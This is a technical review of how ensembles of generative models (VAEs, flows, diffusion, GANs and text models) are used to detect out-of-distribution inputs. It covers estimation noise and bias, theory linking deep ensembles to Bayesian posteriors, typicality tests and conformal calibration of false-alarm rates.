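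In *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024) apply the same decomposition to the predictions of diffusion models. They generate 100 predictions from each of 10 sets of weights and use the variance of the 10 averages as the epistemic part. They don't subtract the noise that remains in each average, but averaging 100 predictions reduces its variance to 1% of that in a single prediction.

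### Importance sampling also adds a bias

A VAE's importance-sampled log-likelihood is the logarithm of an average of K random weights. If the weights have variance c² relative to their squared mean, then for large K the estimate has

$$\text{noise variance} \approx \frac{c^2}{K}, \qquad \text{bias} \approx -\frac{c^2}{2K}$$

The bias is negative because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true mean. Choi and colleagues used K = 16. With that K, if the log-weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 nat, c² is 1.7, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3 nats, and the bias is only −0.05 nats. If their standard deviation is 3 nats, c² is about 8,100 and the approximation fails. The largest of the 16 weights then dominates the average, and the estimate is more than a nat too low on average.

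Repeating the 16-draw estimate and averaging the results reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. The procedure above therefore counts differences in the encoders' accuracy as disagreement. Increasing K would reveal this error, because differences in bias would shrink while disagreement between the decoders would remain.

Diffusion models have a similar problem. Researchers often replace their log-likelihood with a lower bound, which they estimate by adding random noise to the image and measuring how well the network removes it. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood can differ between ensemble members, and repeating the estimate does not reveal the size of the gap.

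### Noise from estimating a trace

For a flow-matching model or another continuous flow, which carries noise $x_0$ to an image $x_1$ with velocity v, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right) dt$$

The trace measures how quickly the flow expands space around the point. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass through the network per dimension, or 3,072 passes at every step for a small colour image. Hutchinson's estimator replaces the trace of a matrix A with zᵀAz, where z is a vector of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate is correct on average and needs only one pass.

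If z is Gaussian and one z serves for the whole path, A is the integral of the derivative matrix over time. The estimate then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(z^\top A z) = 2\sum_i \lambda_i^2$$

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of (A + Aᵀ)/2. Suppose A is 0.5 times the identity matrix in 3,072 dimensions. The noise then has a standard deviation of 39 nats, not far below the 48 nats of disagreement that would cancel the average lead of house numbers in the 2018 Glow. Using random signs instead of Gaussian values would remove the noise entirely in this example, because each z_i² would always be 1. In general, random signs leave only the noise from the off-diagonal entries.

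The members can also share their random draws. Suppose A is 0.50 times the identity for one member and 0.51 times the identity for another, so their true traces differ by 31 nats. With separate Gaussian vectors, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 56 nats. With a shared vector, the standard deviation is 0.8 nats because most of the noise cancels. The same method works for diffusion models if every member receives the same noisy copies of the image. Sharing draws makes the comparison between members more precise, but each log-likelihood remains as noisy as before, so the mean in the WAIC score does not become more precise.

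### The variance of GAN discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that separates them from real ones. In a standard GAN, the ideal discriminator for generator m outputs

$$\log p(x) - \log p_m(x)$$

before conversion to a probability, where p is the density of the real images and p_m that of the generated ones. Wherever both densities are positive, the unknown log p(x) is the same for every member and cancels from the variance. The variance of ideal discriminators would therefore equal the spread of the generators' log-likelihoods, even though nobody can compute those log-likelihoods.

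In practice, discriminators can be far from ideal on images that are neither real nor generated, because they are never trained on such images. Choi and colleagues illustrated this with two-dimensional data. Each discriminator's boundary lay on one side of the data and did not enclose it. The boundaries differed between GANs, so the region where all the discriminators agreed surrounded the data.

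For images, the group used Wasserstein GANs, whose discriminators produce a score that is not a log-ratio of densities. They trained each GAN for 20,000 generator updates, froze the generator, and trained the discriminator for another 4,000 steps. The table gives AUROCs:

| Trained on, tested on | One discriminator | Variance across discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Omniglot | 0.527 | 0.812 |
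| MNIST, notMNIST | 0.927 | 0.998 |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.572 | 0.744 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet at 32×32 | 0.491 | 0.626 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.683 | 0.623 |

Using the variance instead of a single discriminator's score helped most on Gaussian noise. A single discriminator gave noise a higher realism score than almost every handwritten digit, but the scores for noise varied so much across the ensemble that the variance detected all of it. On house numbers, the variance performed slightly worse than a single discriminator's score. Choi and colleagues concluded that the GAN ensemble did not outperform their WAIC ensembles.

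Some of these figures may be copying errors. All eight ensemble results for FashionMNIST are identical to those the same paper gives elsewhere for the KL term of a VAE, so the table above omits them. The MNIST results for flipped digits also match the KL-term results. The Omniglot figure does not, but it comes from the same column, so it needs to be replicated.

### Comparing predictions for the same input

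Many diffusion and flow-matching models are conditional. They receive an input c, such as today's temperature map, and generate an output, such as tomorrow's. An ensemble can then compare outputs without computing a likelihood. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, used this as a baseline, with three flow-matching models that differed only in their initial weights. Each model k predicts an average endpoint $\hat x^{(k)}$, and the score is

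$$S(c) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \big\|\hat x^{(k)} - \bar x\big\|^2$$

where x̄ is the mean of the three endpoints. A high score marks c as out-of-distribution. Using each model's average prediction keeps genuine randomness in the outcome from counting as disagreement.

In one test, the models predicted the next ten positions of a point moving along a spiral, and the OOD inputs were points away from the spiral. In the other, they forecast surface temperatures six hours ahead on a 64×64 grid, and the OOD inputs were maps with an artificial hot spot in a cold region.

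| Score | AUROC, spiral | AUROC, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the output, one model | 0.566 | 0.512 |
| Endpoint variance, three models | 0.688 | 0.863 |
| Diverging Flows, one model | 0.998 | 0.991 |

Diverging Flows, proposed by Tsakonas and colleagues, trains a single model to follow inefficient, curved paths when its input has been altered to look slightly wrong. That model is therefore trained on artificial OOD inputs. The ensemble is not, which makes its weather result respectable. On the spiral, however, a threshold that accepted 95% of valid inputs also led the ensemble to accept 89% of the OOD ones.

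The likelihood baseline computes the density of the generated forecast given the input map, not the density of the map. A model can assign high density to its forecast even when the map is impossible, so a result near chance doesn't show that a density model of the maps would fail.

When an ensemble has few members, endpoints give a more precise variance estimate than log-likelihoods. The variance estimated from three log-likelihoods has a relative standard error of 100%. Three endpoints differ in many coordinates, and if the differences are spread evenly over 50 independent directions, the relative standard error of their total variance is about 14%. The result still depends on which models are in the ensemble. Across three random seeds, the weather AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for the other detectors.

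The ensemble takes three times as much training as a single model, and each forecast takes three runs of the solver, or 150 network evaluations at the 50 steps that Tsakonas and colleagues used. But its forecasts were slightly more accurate than those of a single model, so a forecaster might want it anyway.

Chan and colleagues shorten training with a hypernetwork, which turns random numbers into complete sets of weights for a diffusion model. On CT scans, training the hypernetwork took 49 minutes, compared with 441 for ten separate models. They also introduced the hot-spot test, placing a hot spot in northeastern Canada. It stood out more clearly in their map of epistemic uncertainty than in the maps from ten separate models or from dropout. They report that larger ensembles improve OOD detection.

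Tsakonas and colleagues did not use endpoint variance for tasks such as generating a house number from a handwritten digit, where one valid input has many correct outputs. Starting every model from the same noise would remove some of the variation between their outputs, because models that differ only in their random seed tend to turn the same noise into similar images.

### Agreement about the answer

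The members of an ensemble can agree on the label for an out-of-distribution input. For example, five classifiers trained on animals and vehicles might all label an image of a house number as a truck. The ensemble's uncertainty about the label would then be low, although the image is clearly out-of-distribution.

The usual measure of disagreement about an answer is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. Write p_m for member m's distribution over answers, p̄ for their average and H for entropy:

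$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If two members each assign 50% probability to each of two answers, I is zero because their predictions are the same, though uncertain. If one assigns 90% and 10% and the other assigns 10% and 90%, the average is still 50% each, but I is 0.37 nats. With M members, I cannot exceed log M, because the most we can learn from an answer is which member produced it.

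Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that this cap, 1.6 nats for five members, makes mutual information unsuitable for OOD detection, because inputs that are unfamiliar to very different degrees can get almost the same score. They trained five classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture in which 20% of the images were house numbers from SVHN. The SVHN images did not have consistently higher mutual information than the CIFAR-10 images. Discarding the most uncertain images first also worked less well when uncertainty was measured by mutual information than by the classifier's highest class probability.

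*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that mutual information separated CIFAR-10 from OOD images most reliably, but warns that the result may depend on the kind of shift. The two findings are compatible because the 2025 paper compared only three measures of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information could be the best of the three and still be worse than a simple class probability.

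Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system also needs an estimate of how probable the input is under the training distribution, and they mention ensembles of generative models as one way to get it. Their argument also applies to endpoint variance. For example, if three weather models predict similar temperatures for tomorrow, today's map may still be physically impossible.

### Uncertainty about a generated image

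Other diffusion ensembles measure whether a model can be trusted to generate a particular image. *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (Berry, Brando and Meger, 2024) built five versions of a model that generates images of a requested class. The versions share almost all their weights, but each has its own layer for representing the class label. This design reduces the number of trained parameters from 456 million to 512,000 and the training time by 87%.

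To generate an image, the program starts with one version and later branches into all five. Right after the branch, it compares their predictions μ_1, …, μ_5 for the next step:

$$\hat I = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{-\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}\right)$$

For small differences, this is about twice the variance of the predictions, summed over coordinates. For large differences it levels off at log 5, which is why Berry and colleagues measure it soon after the branch. The formula is better understood as a measure of distance whose values depend on the scale of the model's internal representation. Berry and colleagues call it an estimate of mutual information, but their sampler adds no noise at each step, so five distinct predictions would each identify their version perfectly, and the true mutual information would always be log 5.

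Berry and colleagues tested the uncertainty score on classes with 1, 10, 100 or 1,300 training images. Average uncertainty was higher for classes with fewer images. Some of the disagreement between the five versions of the model comes from the data, because each version received its own random selection of training images. In the one-image classes, each version probably trained on a different image. The experiment did not test OOD detection, since every class was in the training set and the score applies to a requested class, not to an image from elsewhere.

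*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* compares a generated image with versions made from the same noise using other sampled weights. The method samples only the weights of the network's last layer and converts the images to feature vectors with a pretrained network. Widely scattered features mean high uncertainty. Keeping the 10,000 least uncertain of 12,000 images improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 9.46 to 7.89. Comparing pixels instead of features produced a score that mostly reflected background clutter. Pixel-based endpoint scores may have the same weakness on photographs.

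These experiments did not test OOD detection either. To score an image the model did not generate, a detector would first have to find noise that the model maps to that image. For an unfamiliar image, no such noise may exist under some of the sampled weights.

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* criticises posteriors that cover only the last layer because they ignore uncertainty in the rest of the network. It separates the two sources of variance at each step of a diffusion model that turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$:

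$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_{t-1}|x_t) = \tilde\beta_t I + b_t^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the noise that the network predicts, and $b_t$ and $\tilde\beta_t$ are constants fixed by the sampler. The first term is the sampler's noise, whose size is known exactly, so only the second term has to be estimated. The paper's method estimates it using a random subset of weights from all layers and sums the results over the steps. On a toy dataset of nine separate clusters, the method gave high uncertainty to samples that fell between clusters, while the last-layer version gave them low uncertainty. Such samples are unlike the training data, so the test resembles OOD detection, except that the model generated all of the samples itself.

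### Ensembles of text models

Autoregressive text models compute exact log-likelihoods, but these depend heavily on text length. A text's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which is zero or negative. At an average of −3 nats per token, a 20-token text scores −60 and a 200-token text scores −600. A fixed threshold would mostly flag long texts, so researchers usually divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens.

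Dividing a text's log-likelihoods by its length L in tokens divides the mean in the WAIC score by L but the variance by L². Relative to the mean, the variance penalty on a 200-token text therefore gets a tenth of the weight that it gets on a 20-token text. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid this, because it is also divided by L.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), by Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales, studied ensembles of translation and speech recognition models. These models estimate the probability of an output given an input, but not the probability of the input itself, so Malinin and Gales used disagreement about the output as a sign that the input was out-of-distribution.

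One of their measures is the mutual information defined above, with the next token or the whole output as the answer. For whole outputs the cap matters, because a long text usually contains enough clues to identify the member that produced it. The mutual information is then close to log M even for familiar inputs. They also used the reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence:

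$$I_{\text{rev}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_m) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\bar p}\Big[\log\bar p(y) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_m(y)\Big]$$

The reverse mutual information has no upper bound. If one member gives two tokens probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, and a second member swaps them, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, almost its maximum of log 2. The reverse mutual information is 2.8 nats and would keep growing as the members became more confident.

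The quantity in the square brackets is the log of the average likelihood minus the average log-likelihood. For an image, it measures how far the posterior would move if the image were added to the training data. Here the ensemble averages this quantity over outputs it might generate. A detector for text written by someone else could instead compute it on that text, using language models that estimate the text's probability.

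Running many large text models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers train one model to reproduce the range of an ensemble's predictions. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2023) did this for translation, and the single model detected OOD inputs better than a deep ensemble while matching its translation quality. The researchers also reduced training compute by distilling from snapshots of one training run instead of separately trained models. Since the distilled model outperformed a deep ensemble, distillation must have changed the uncertainty estimates in a way that helped detection, rather than only copying the ensemble's disagreement.

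## What can be proved about randomly initialised ensembles

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds. This is enough to prove exactly what their spread estimates, for any architecture and any image, but not that the spread will be large on unfamiliar images. The theorems that come closest to showing this need assumptions that image models don't meet or that nobody has checked.

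### What the spread estimates

Once the training set and an input x are fixed, the log-likelihood l(x) from a newly trained member depends only on its seed. Independent seeds give independent draws from one distribution, so the usual variance estimate s²(x), with divisor M − 1, is unbiased:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s^2(x)\big] = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}\big[l(x)\big]$$

This holds for both in-distribution and OOD inputs and for any training procedure, even one that stops too early, as long as the variance is finite. Two members are enough, and the estimate is then half the squared difference between their log-likelihoods.

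If each ensemble member is a single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood, all members assign the same log-likelihood to any given input, however far it is from the data, so the seed variance is zero everywhere. Any proof that the variance is large on OOD inputs must therefore assume something about the model.

### The error that members share

Let t(x) be the log-likelihood that an accurate model would give x, and μ(x) the average log-likelihood over all possible seeds. (Where the true density is zero, its logarithm is −∞, so t(x) has to come from a slightly blurred version of the true distribution.) A member's expected squared error is then

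$$\mathbb{E}\big[(l(x)-t(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}\big[l(x)\big] + \big(\mu(x)-t(x)\big)^2$$

Averaging the log-likelihoods of M members divides the variance by M but leaves the last term, the squared shared error, unchanged.

The variance is therefore a lower bound on the expected squared error, so a large spread proves that some members are wrong. In the earlier example, the members' log-likelihoods for image B ranged from −6,160 to −6,040, so at least one of them must be wrong by 60 nats or more. The shared error may still be large when the spread is small.

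More members would not reveal the shared error, because the members depend only on the training set and the seeds. Suppose one distribution contains no house numbers, and another is identical except that one image in 100,000 is a house number. A training set of 50,000 images from the second distribution has a 61% chance of containing no house numbers. If it contains none, the same images could have come from the first distribution, and with the same seeds they would produce the same ensemble. The spread on a house number is therefore the same whether house numbers are impossible or merely rare.

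### Whether the members are posterior samples

Choi and colleagues treated their five models as approximate samples from the posterior. The Bayesian interpretations of the variance and the disagreement score both depend on this assumption.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, proved that it is false in general. They describe training as gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from initial weights drawn from a distribution Q₀. If the loss has countably many local minima m₁, m₂, …, and Θ_i is the set of initial weights from which training leads to m_i, the final weights of each member follow

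$$Q_\infty = \sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i}$$

where δ denotes a distribution with all its probability at one point. A minimum's share of the members depends on how many initial weights lead to it. Its share of the posterior depends on how well it and the weights around it fit the data, and on the prior.

The share of initial weights that lead to a solution can be very different from that solution's posterior probability. Suppose training leads to solution A from 70% of initial weights and to solution B from the rest, but B's total log-likelihood on the training set is 10 nats higher. If the prior density and the curvature are the same at both solutions, B's posterior probability is e^10, or about 22,000, times A's. For an image whose log-likelihoods under A and B differ by 100 nats, the variance across seeds is 0.7 × 0.3 × 100² = 2,100, but the variance between the two solutions under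 the posterior is only about 0.45. The ensemble can also have too little variance, because all members that reach A are identical, whereas a posterior spreads out around each solution.

The theorem applies to a general loss, including the negative log-likelihood of a density model. It leaves out minibatch noise and assumes that training runs forever. Real networks also tend to have a continuum of minima, but Wild and colleagues argue that the result would still depend on the initial weights.

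Wild's group also proved that ensemble members do become posterior samples after unlimited training if each training step includes suitable random noise and a term for the prior. In practice, these additions may make little difference. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima, the group trained 20 members from the same starting points with and without the noise. The members ended up in the same minima either way, and 16 of the 20 shared their minimum with no other member. On eight regression datasets, neither ordinary ensembles nor the two modified kinds consistently performed best.

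### A prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a deep ensemble is an exact posterior. The two results are compatible because they treat the prior differently. Wild and colleagues fix it in advance, while Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues learn it from the training data D, an approach that statisticians call empirical Bayes. They choose the prior π that maximises the marginal likelihood:

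$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[p(D|\theta)\big]$$

The optimal prior maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so a prior is optimal when it puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood. If all M ensemble members have such weights, one optimal prior gives each member probability 1/M. The members fit the training data equally well, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the posterior equals the prior.

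The proof applies to any model with a well-defined likelihood, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explicitly include generative models. But it does not constrain the spread, because a prior with all its probability on one member is also optimal and has zero spread. They acknowledge that their criterion does not determine which optimal prior gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that optimal priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial.

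The members of a density ensemble also probably don't reach a global maximum. The training likelihood of a Gaussian mixture can grow without limit as one component shrinks onto a single training point, so a maximum exists only if the developer restricts the weights. Many components went unused in the Gaussian mixtures that Laine and Tomlin trained, so training had clearly stopped at local optima.

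The disagreement score has an exact meaning under this prior. If the prior stays fixed when a new input x joins the data, Bayes' rule gives each member a posterior probability equal to its normalised likelihood w_m, and the score is computed from these w_m. However, full empirical Bayes would relearn the prior with x included, which means retraining the members.

A weaker claim is that deep ensembles are approximately Bayesian, and *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) sets out assumptions under which this holds. For a detector, the approximation must also preserve the variance on unfamiliar inputs, and the example with solutions A and B shows that this variance can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

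### Infinitely wide networks

For very wide networks trained to predict a number, there is an exact formula for what the seed changes. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use two functions that compare a pair of inputs:

- **K(x, x′)** is the covariance, across seeds, of an untrained network's outputs at x and x′.
- **Θ(x, x′)**, the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs at x and x′ with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x.

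Let X be the training inputs, Y their correct outputs and f₀ the untrained network. As the width goes to infinity, a network trained to convergence on squared error computes f(x) = μ(x) + γ(x), with

$$\mu(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y, \qquad \gamma(x) = f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1} f_0(X)$$

Here μ is the same for every seed, so all members share any error in it. They differ only in γ, which does not contain the training outputs Y. The spread therefore depends on the training inputs but not on their outputs, so replacing every output with a random number would not change it.

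For example, take one training input X with output Y, and one new input x. Suppose that K is 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between the two, and that Θ is 2 for each input with itself and 0.8 between the two. The ratio Θ(x, X)/Θ(X, X) is then 0.4, so the members' mean prediction at x is 0.4Y and their variance is 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4² = 0.76. If Y is 1 and the correct output at x is 10, the squared shared error is about 92, but the variance is still 0.76.

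This variance is not a posterior variance. Bayesian regression with Θ as the prior covariance gives the same mean as the ensemble, but its variance at x is 2 − 0.8²/2 = 1.68. With K as the prior covariance, the variance is 0.75. He et al. prove that a standard ensemble's variance always lies between these two posterior variances when the training outputs contain no noise. Whether the ensemble understates the uncertainty therefore depends on which prior is appropriate.

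They also found a way to turn the members into exact samples from the posterior with prior Θ. Each member's output gets an extra random function δ that training does not change:

$$\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\,\theta^*$$

The vector θ* is a second random draw of initial weights, with the final layer set to zero. It supplies the part of Θ missing from K. In the limit of infinite width, the trained members are independent samples from the posterior, and at every input their variance is at least that of a standard ensemble.

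The larger variance helped in some experiments. He and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and printed letters from notMNIST, counting every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had an error rate more than 15 percentage points lower than standard ones. They found no clear difference with CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

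*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (2020) studies a related method, which draws a random function from a prior and trains a network to reproduce it on the training inputs. The network's error on a new input is the uncertainty estimate. The paper proves that this estimate never falls below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian posterior, and that it shrinks to zero with more data. However, the posterior can assign low uncertainty to wrong predictions if its prior is unsuitable. The method needs no labels, so it could serve as an OOD detector, but the proof does not cover the spread of log-likelihoods across models trained to fit the data.

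| Result | Main assumptions | Applies to density models? |
|---|---|---|
| Members do not follow the posterior (Wild and colleagues) | Infinitely small steps, countably many minima | Yes |
| Members are a posterior under a learned prior (Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues) | Every member maximises the likelihood | Yes, if a maximum exists and training finds it |
| Modified members are exact posterior samples (He and colleagues) | Infinite width, squared error | No, only regression |
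| Uncertainty is never below the posterior's (*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*) | A random function from the prior as the training target | No, only regression |

Flow-matching models come closest to the setting of the proof, because they learn a velocity by minimising squared error. The analysis by He and colleagues might therefore describe how the velocities of very wide flow-matching networks vary between seeds. But nobody has extended the proof to flow-matching training, which draws fresh noise at every step instead of using a fixed list of inputs and outputs, or to the log-likelihood, which depends on the velocity and its derivatives along a whole path.

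### Requiring every member to accept an input

Laine and Tomlin tried to prove that an ensemble can correct the errors of its members. Their rule accepts an input only if it is in every member's typical set. For a group of n inputs and a model q with entropy h_q, they define the typical set as

$$T_q = \Big\{(x_1,\dots,x_n) : \Big|-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log q(x_i) - h_q\Big| < \varepsilon\Big\}$$

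A detector that judges inputs one at a time uses n = 1.

They prove two theorems, both for sufficiently large n. The first concerns the overlap of K models q₁, …, q_K with the true distribution p. Write d_k for KL(p‖q_k), which is small if model k fits well. If

$$n < \frac{1}{4\varepsilon}\log\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{\frac{K-1}{K}+\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_k < \frac{1}{n}\log\!\left(\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}e^{-4n\varepsilon} - \frac{K-1}{\varepsilon K}\right) + 3\varepsilon$$

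for every k, then the region that all the typical sets share with the true one has a volume above zero.

The other theorem states that models that differ enough have little overlap. For two models a and b and a fraction r between 0 and 1, if

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_a\|q_b) > h_b - h_a - 3\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{r(1-\varepsilon)e^{-2n\varepsilon} - 2\varepsilon}$$

then b's typical set covers less than a fraction r of the volume of a's.

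Models can fit the data well and still differ this much, because each can put some probability in a different region that contains no data. Laine and Tomlin conclude that the region accepted by all the models must lie almost entirely inside the true typical set.

The two theorems don't guarantee that the region all the models accept is close to the true typical set. Suppose the true typical set has a volume of 1, and each of five models has a typical set with a volume of 1,000. All five contain the true set and the same extra region with a volume of 9, but otherwise they don't overlap. Any two then share only 1% of their volume, and the shared region includes the whole true set, which is consistent with both theorems. Yet 90% of the accepted region is outside the true typical set, because all five models wrongly include the same extra region, and neither theorem limits such shared errors.

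The conditions are also very hard to meet. With five models and ε = 0.01, the cap on n is

$$\frac{1}{0.04}\log\frac{0.98}{0.81} \approx 4.8$$

so n can be at most 4. But the proof also needs n to be large enough for each typical set to hold more than 99% of its distribution's probability. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, this takes about 33,000 inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, it takes about 100 million. Changing ε doesn't help, because the number of inputs needed grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, while the cap grows only like 1/ε.

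Laine and Tomlin describe the theorems as motivation and advise against using them to choose ε or n. The proofs don't involve random seeds, and nothing shows that training from different seeds produces models that differ as much as the second theorem requires. If the members are nearly identical, as diffusion models trained on enough data can be, the rule is equivalent to testing typicality under one model.

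The rule worked well in their experiment with 100-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians. They drew 1,000 samples from each of the five fitted models and kept those that were typical under all five. About 40% of all the samples were truly typical, compared with 94.8% of those kept. The rule accepted 39.9% of the samples, which implies that it kept nearly all the truly typical ones and only about 3% of the others.

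The theorems do not cover the experiment, which used n = 1 and an ε large enough for each typical set to hold about 95% of its distribution. In 100 dimensions, that takes an ε of roughly 15 nats, whereas the overlap theorem requires ε to be below 0.067 for five models. The anomalies also favoured the method, because each came from errors in one member that the other members were unlikely to have.

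Two of the figures Laine and Tomlin report are inconsistent. They state that the joint test accepted 96.6% of samples from the true distribution, but that one of the five models accepted only 93.2% on its own. An input passes the joint test only if it passes all five individual tests, so the joint rate can't be higher than 93.2% on the same samples with the same thresholds.

### No score works on every distribution

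Laine and Tomlin also bound the missed detections of a typicality test that uses the true density p. If n inputs come from another distribution Q, the probability that the test accepts them is below

$$e^{-n\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p) + H(Q) - H(p) - 3\varepsilon\right)} + 3\varepsilon$$

for sufficiently large n. The sum KL(Q‖p) + H(Q) is the average negative log-likelihood of Q's inputs. If these inputs have the same average log-likelihood as in-distribution data, or a higher one, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. It is therefore uninformative about simple images with high likelihoods, even though the typicality test was designed to catch them.

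A better proof could improve the bound for some distributions but not for all, because Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that for every score there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than chance.

The construction that moves each sample to a different point with the same score can simultaneously defeat every score that depends only on the members' log-likelihoods. For example, an ensemble might consist of five Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions with unit covariance and different means. Each log-likelihood depends only on the distance from x to that member's mean. The five means lie in a four-dimensional flat subspace, and rotating x around this subspace leaves all five distances unchanged. We can draw samples from the true distribution and rotate each one until its offset from the subspace points in a single chosen direction. The rotated samples occupy only five of the 3,072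 dimensions, so they are very different from the originals, but every member gives each sample the same log-likelihood as before. The mean, the variance, the WAIC score, the disagreement score and the joint typicality test therefore do no better than chance at distinguishing the rotated samples from the originals.

More members would add constraints, but 200 Gaussians would still leave thousands of dimensions in which to rotate. Such distributions may be rare in practice, but because they exist, a proof of good detection must restrict the OOD distributions it covers. None of the theorems about random seeds does this in a way that a developer could check for photographs.

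### A guarantee on false alarms

A developer can guarantee the false-alarm rate of any fixed score, however poor the ensemble. The method requires in-distribution inputs that played no part in training the members or choosing the score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the statistics behind it. Let a be a score that is higher for more anomalous inputs, such as the spread or the negative of the WAIC score. With N calibration inputs c₁, …, c_N, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

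$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : a(c_i) \ge a(x)\}}{N+1}$$

where # counts the calibration inputs that are at least as anomalous as x. The detector flags x if p(x) is at most the chosen rate.

For a 5% false-alarm rate with 999 calibration inputs:

1. Compute the score of each calibration input with the finished ensemble.
2. Sort the scores in ascending order of anomaly.
3. Flag a new input if it is more anomalous than the 950th.

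If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, all 1,000 inputs are interchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank. Its probability of ranking in the top 50 is therefore 50/1,000, or 5%, and ties can only lower this. This holds for any ensemble members, however many there are and however accurately they estimate the variance. Bomatter and colleagues make the same point about their flow-based detector, noting that a worse model should increase missed detections but not false alarms.

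Laine and Tomlin's rule causes extra false alarms because any one member can reject an input, but calibration controls these too. The developer can measure how far each calibration input is from typical under each of the five members, use the largest deviation as the input's score, and set one threshold on these scores. The false-alarm rate is then at most 5%, however strongly the members' errors are correlated.

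The guarantee fails if the developer uses the calibration inputs to choose the weight λ on the variance, or tries several scores on them and keeps the most convenient one. It also fails if in-distribution data changes after calibration, for example because users switch to a new camera.

The 5% rate is an average over calibration sets. Across sets of 999 inputs, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points and is usually between 3.7% and 6.4%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, a developer can use the 961st score as the threshold instead of the 950th. Bates and colleagues derive a stronger bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so a developer can choose the threshold after seeing the calibration scores.

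Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector that catches every OOD input and has a 5% false-alarm rate will raise 100 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones on 100,000 inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values can also control the expected share of false alarms among all flagged inputs when the detector tests many inputs together. This stricter test may flag fewer OOD inputs.

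None of this limits missed detections. A detector that flags 5% of inputs at random meets the guarantee exactly but misses 95% of OOD inputs. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 would still flag very few images of house numbers after its likelihood threshold had been calibrated. To bound missed detections, a developer needs examples from a specific OOD distribution. If the detector flags 100 out of 100 independent examples, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than 3% of inputs from that distribution, but the result does not extend to other distributions.
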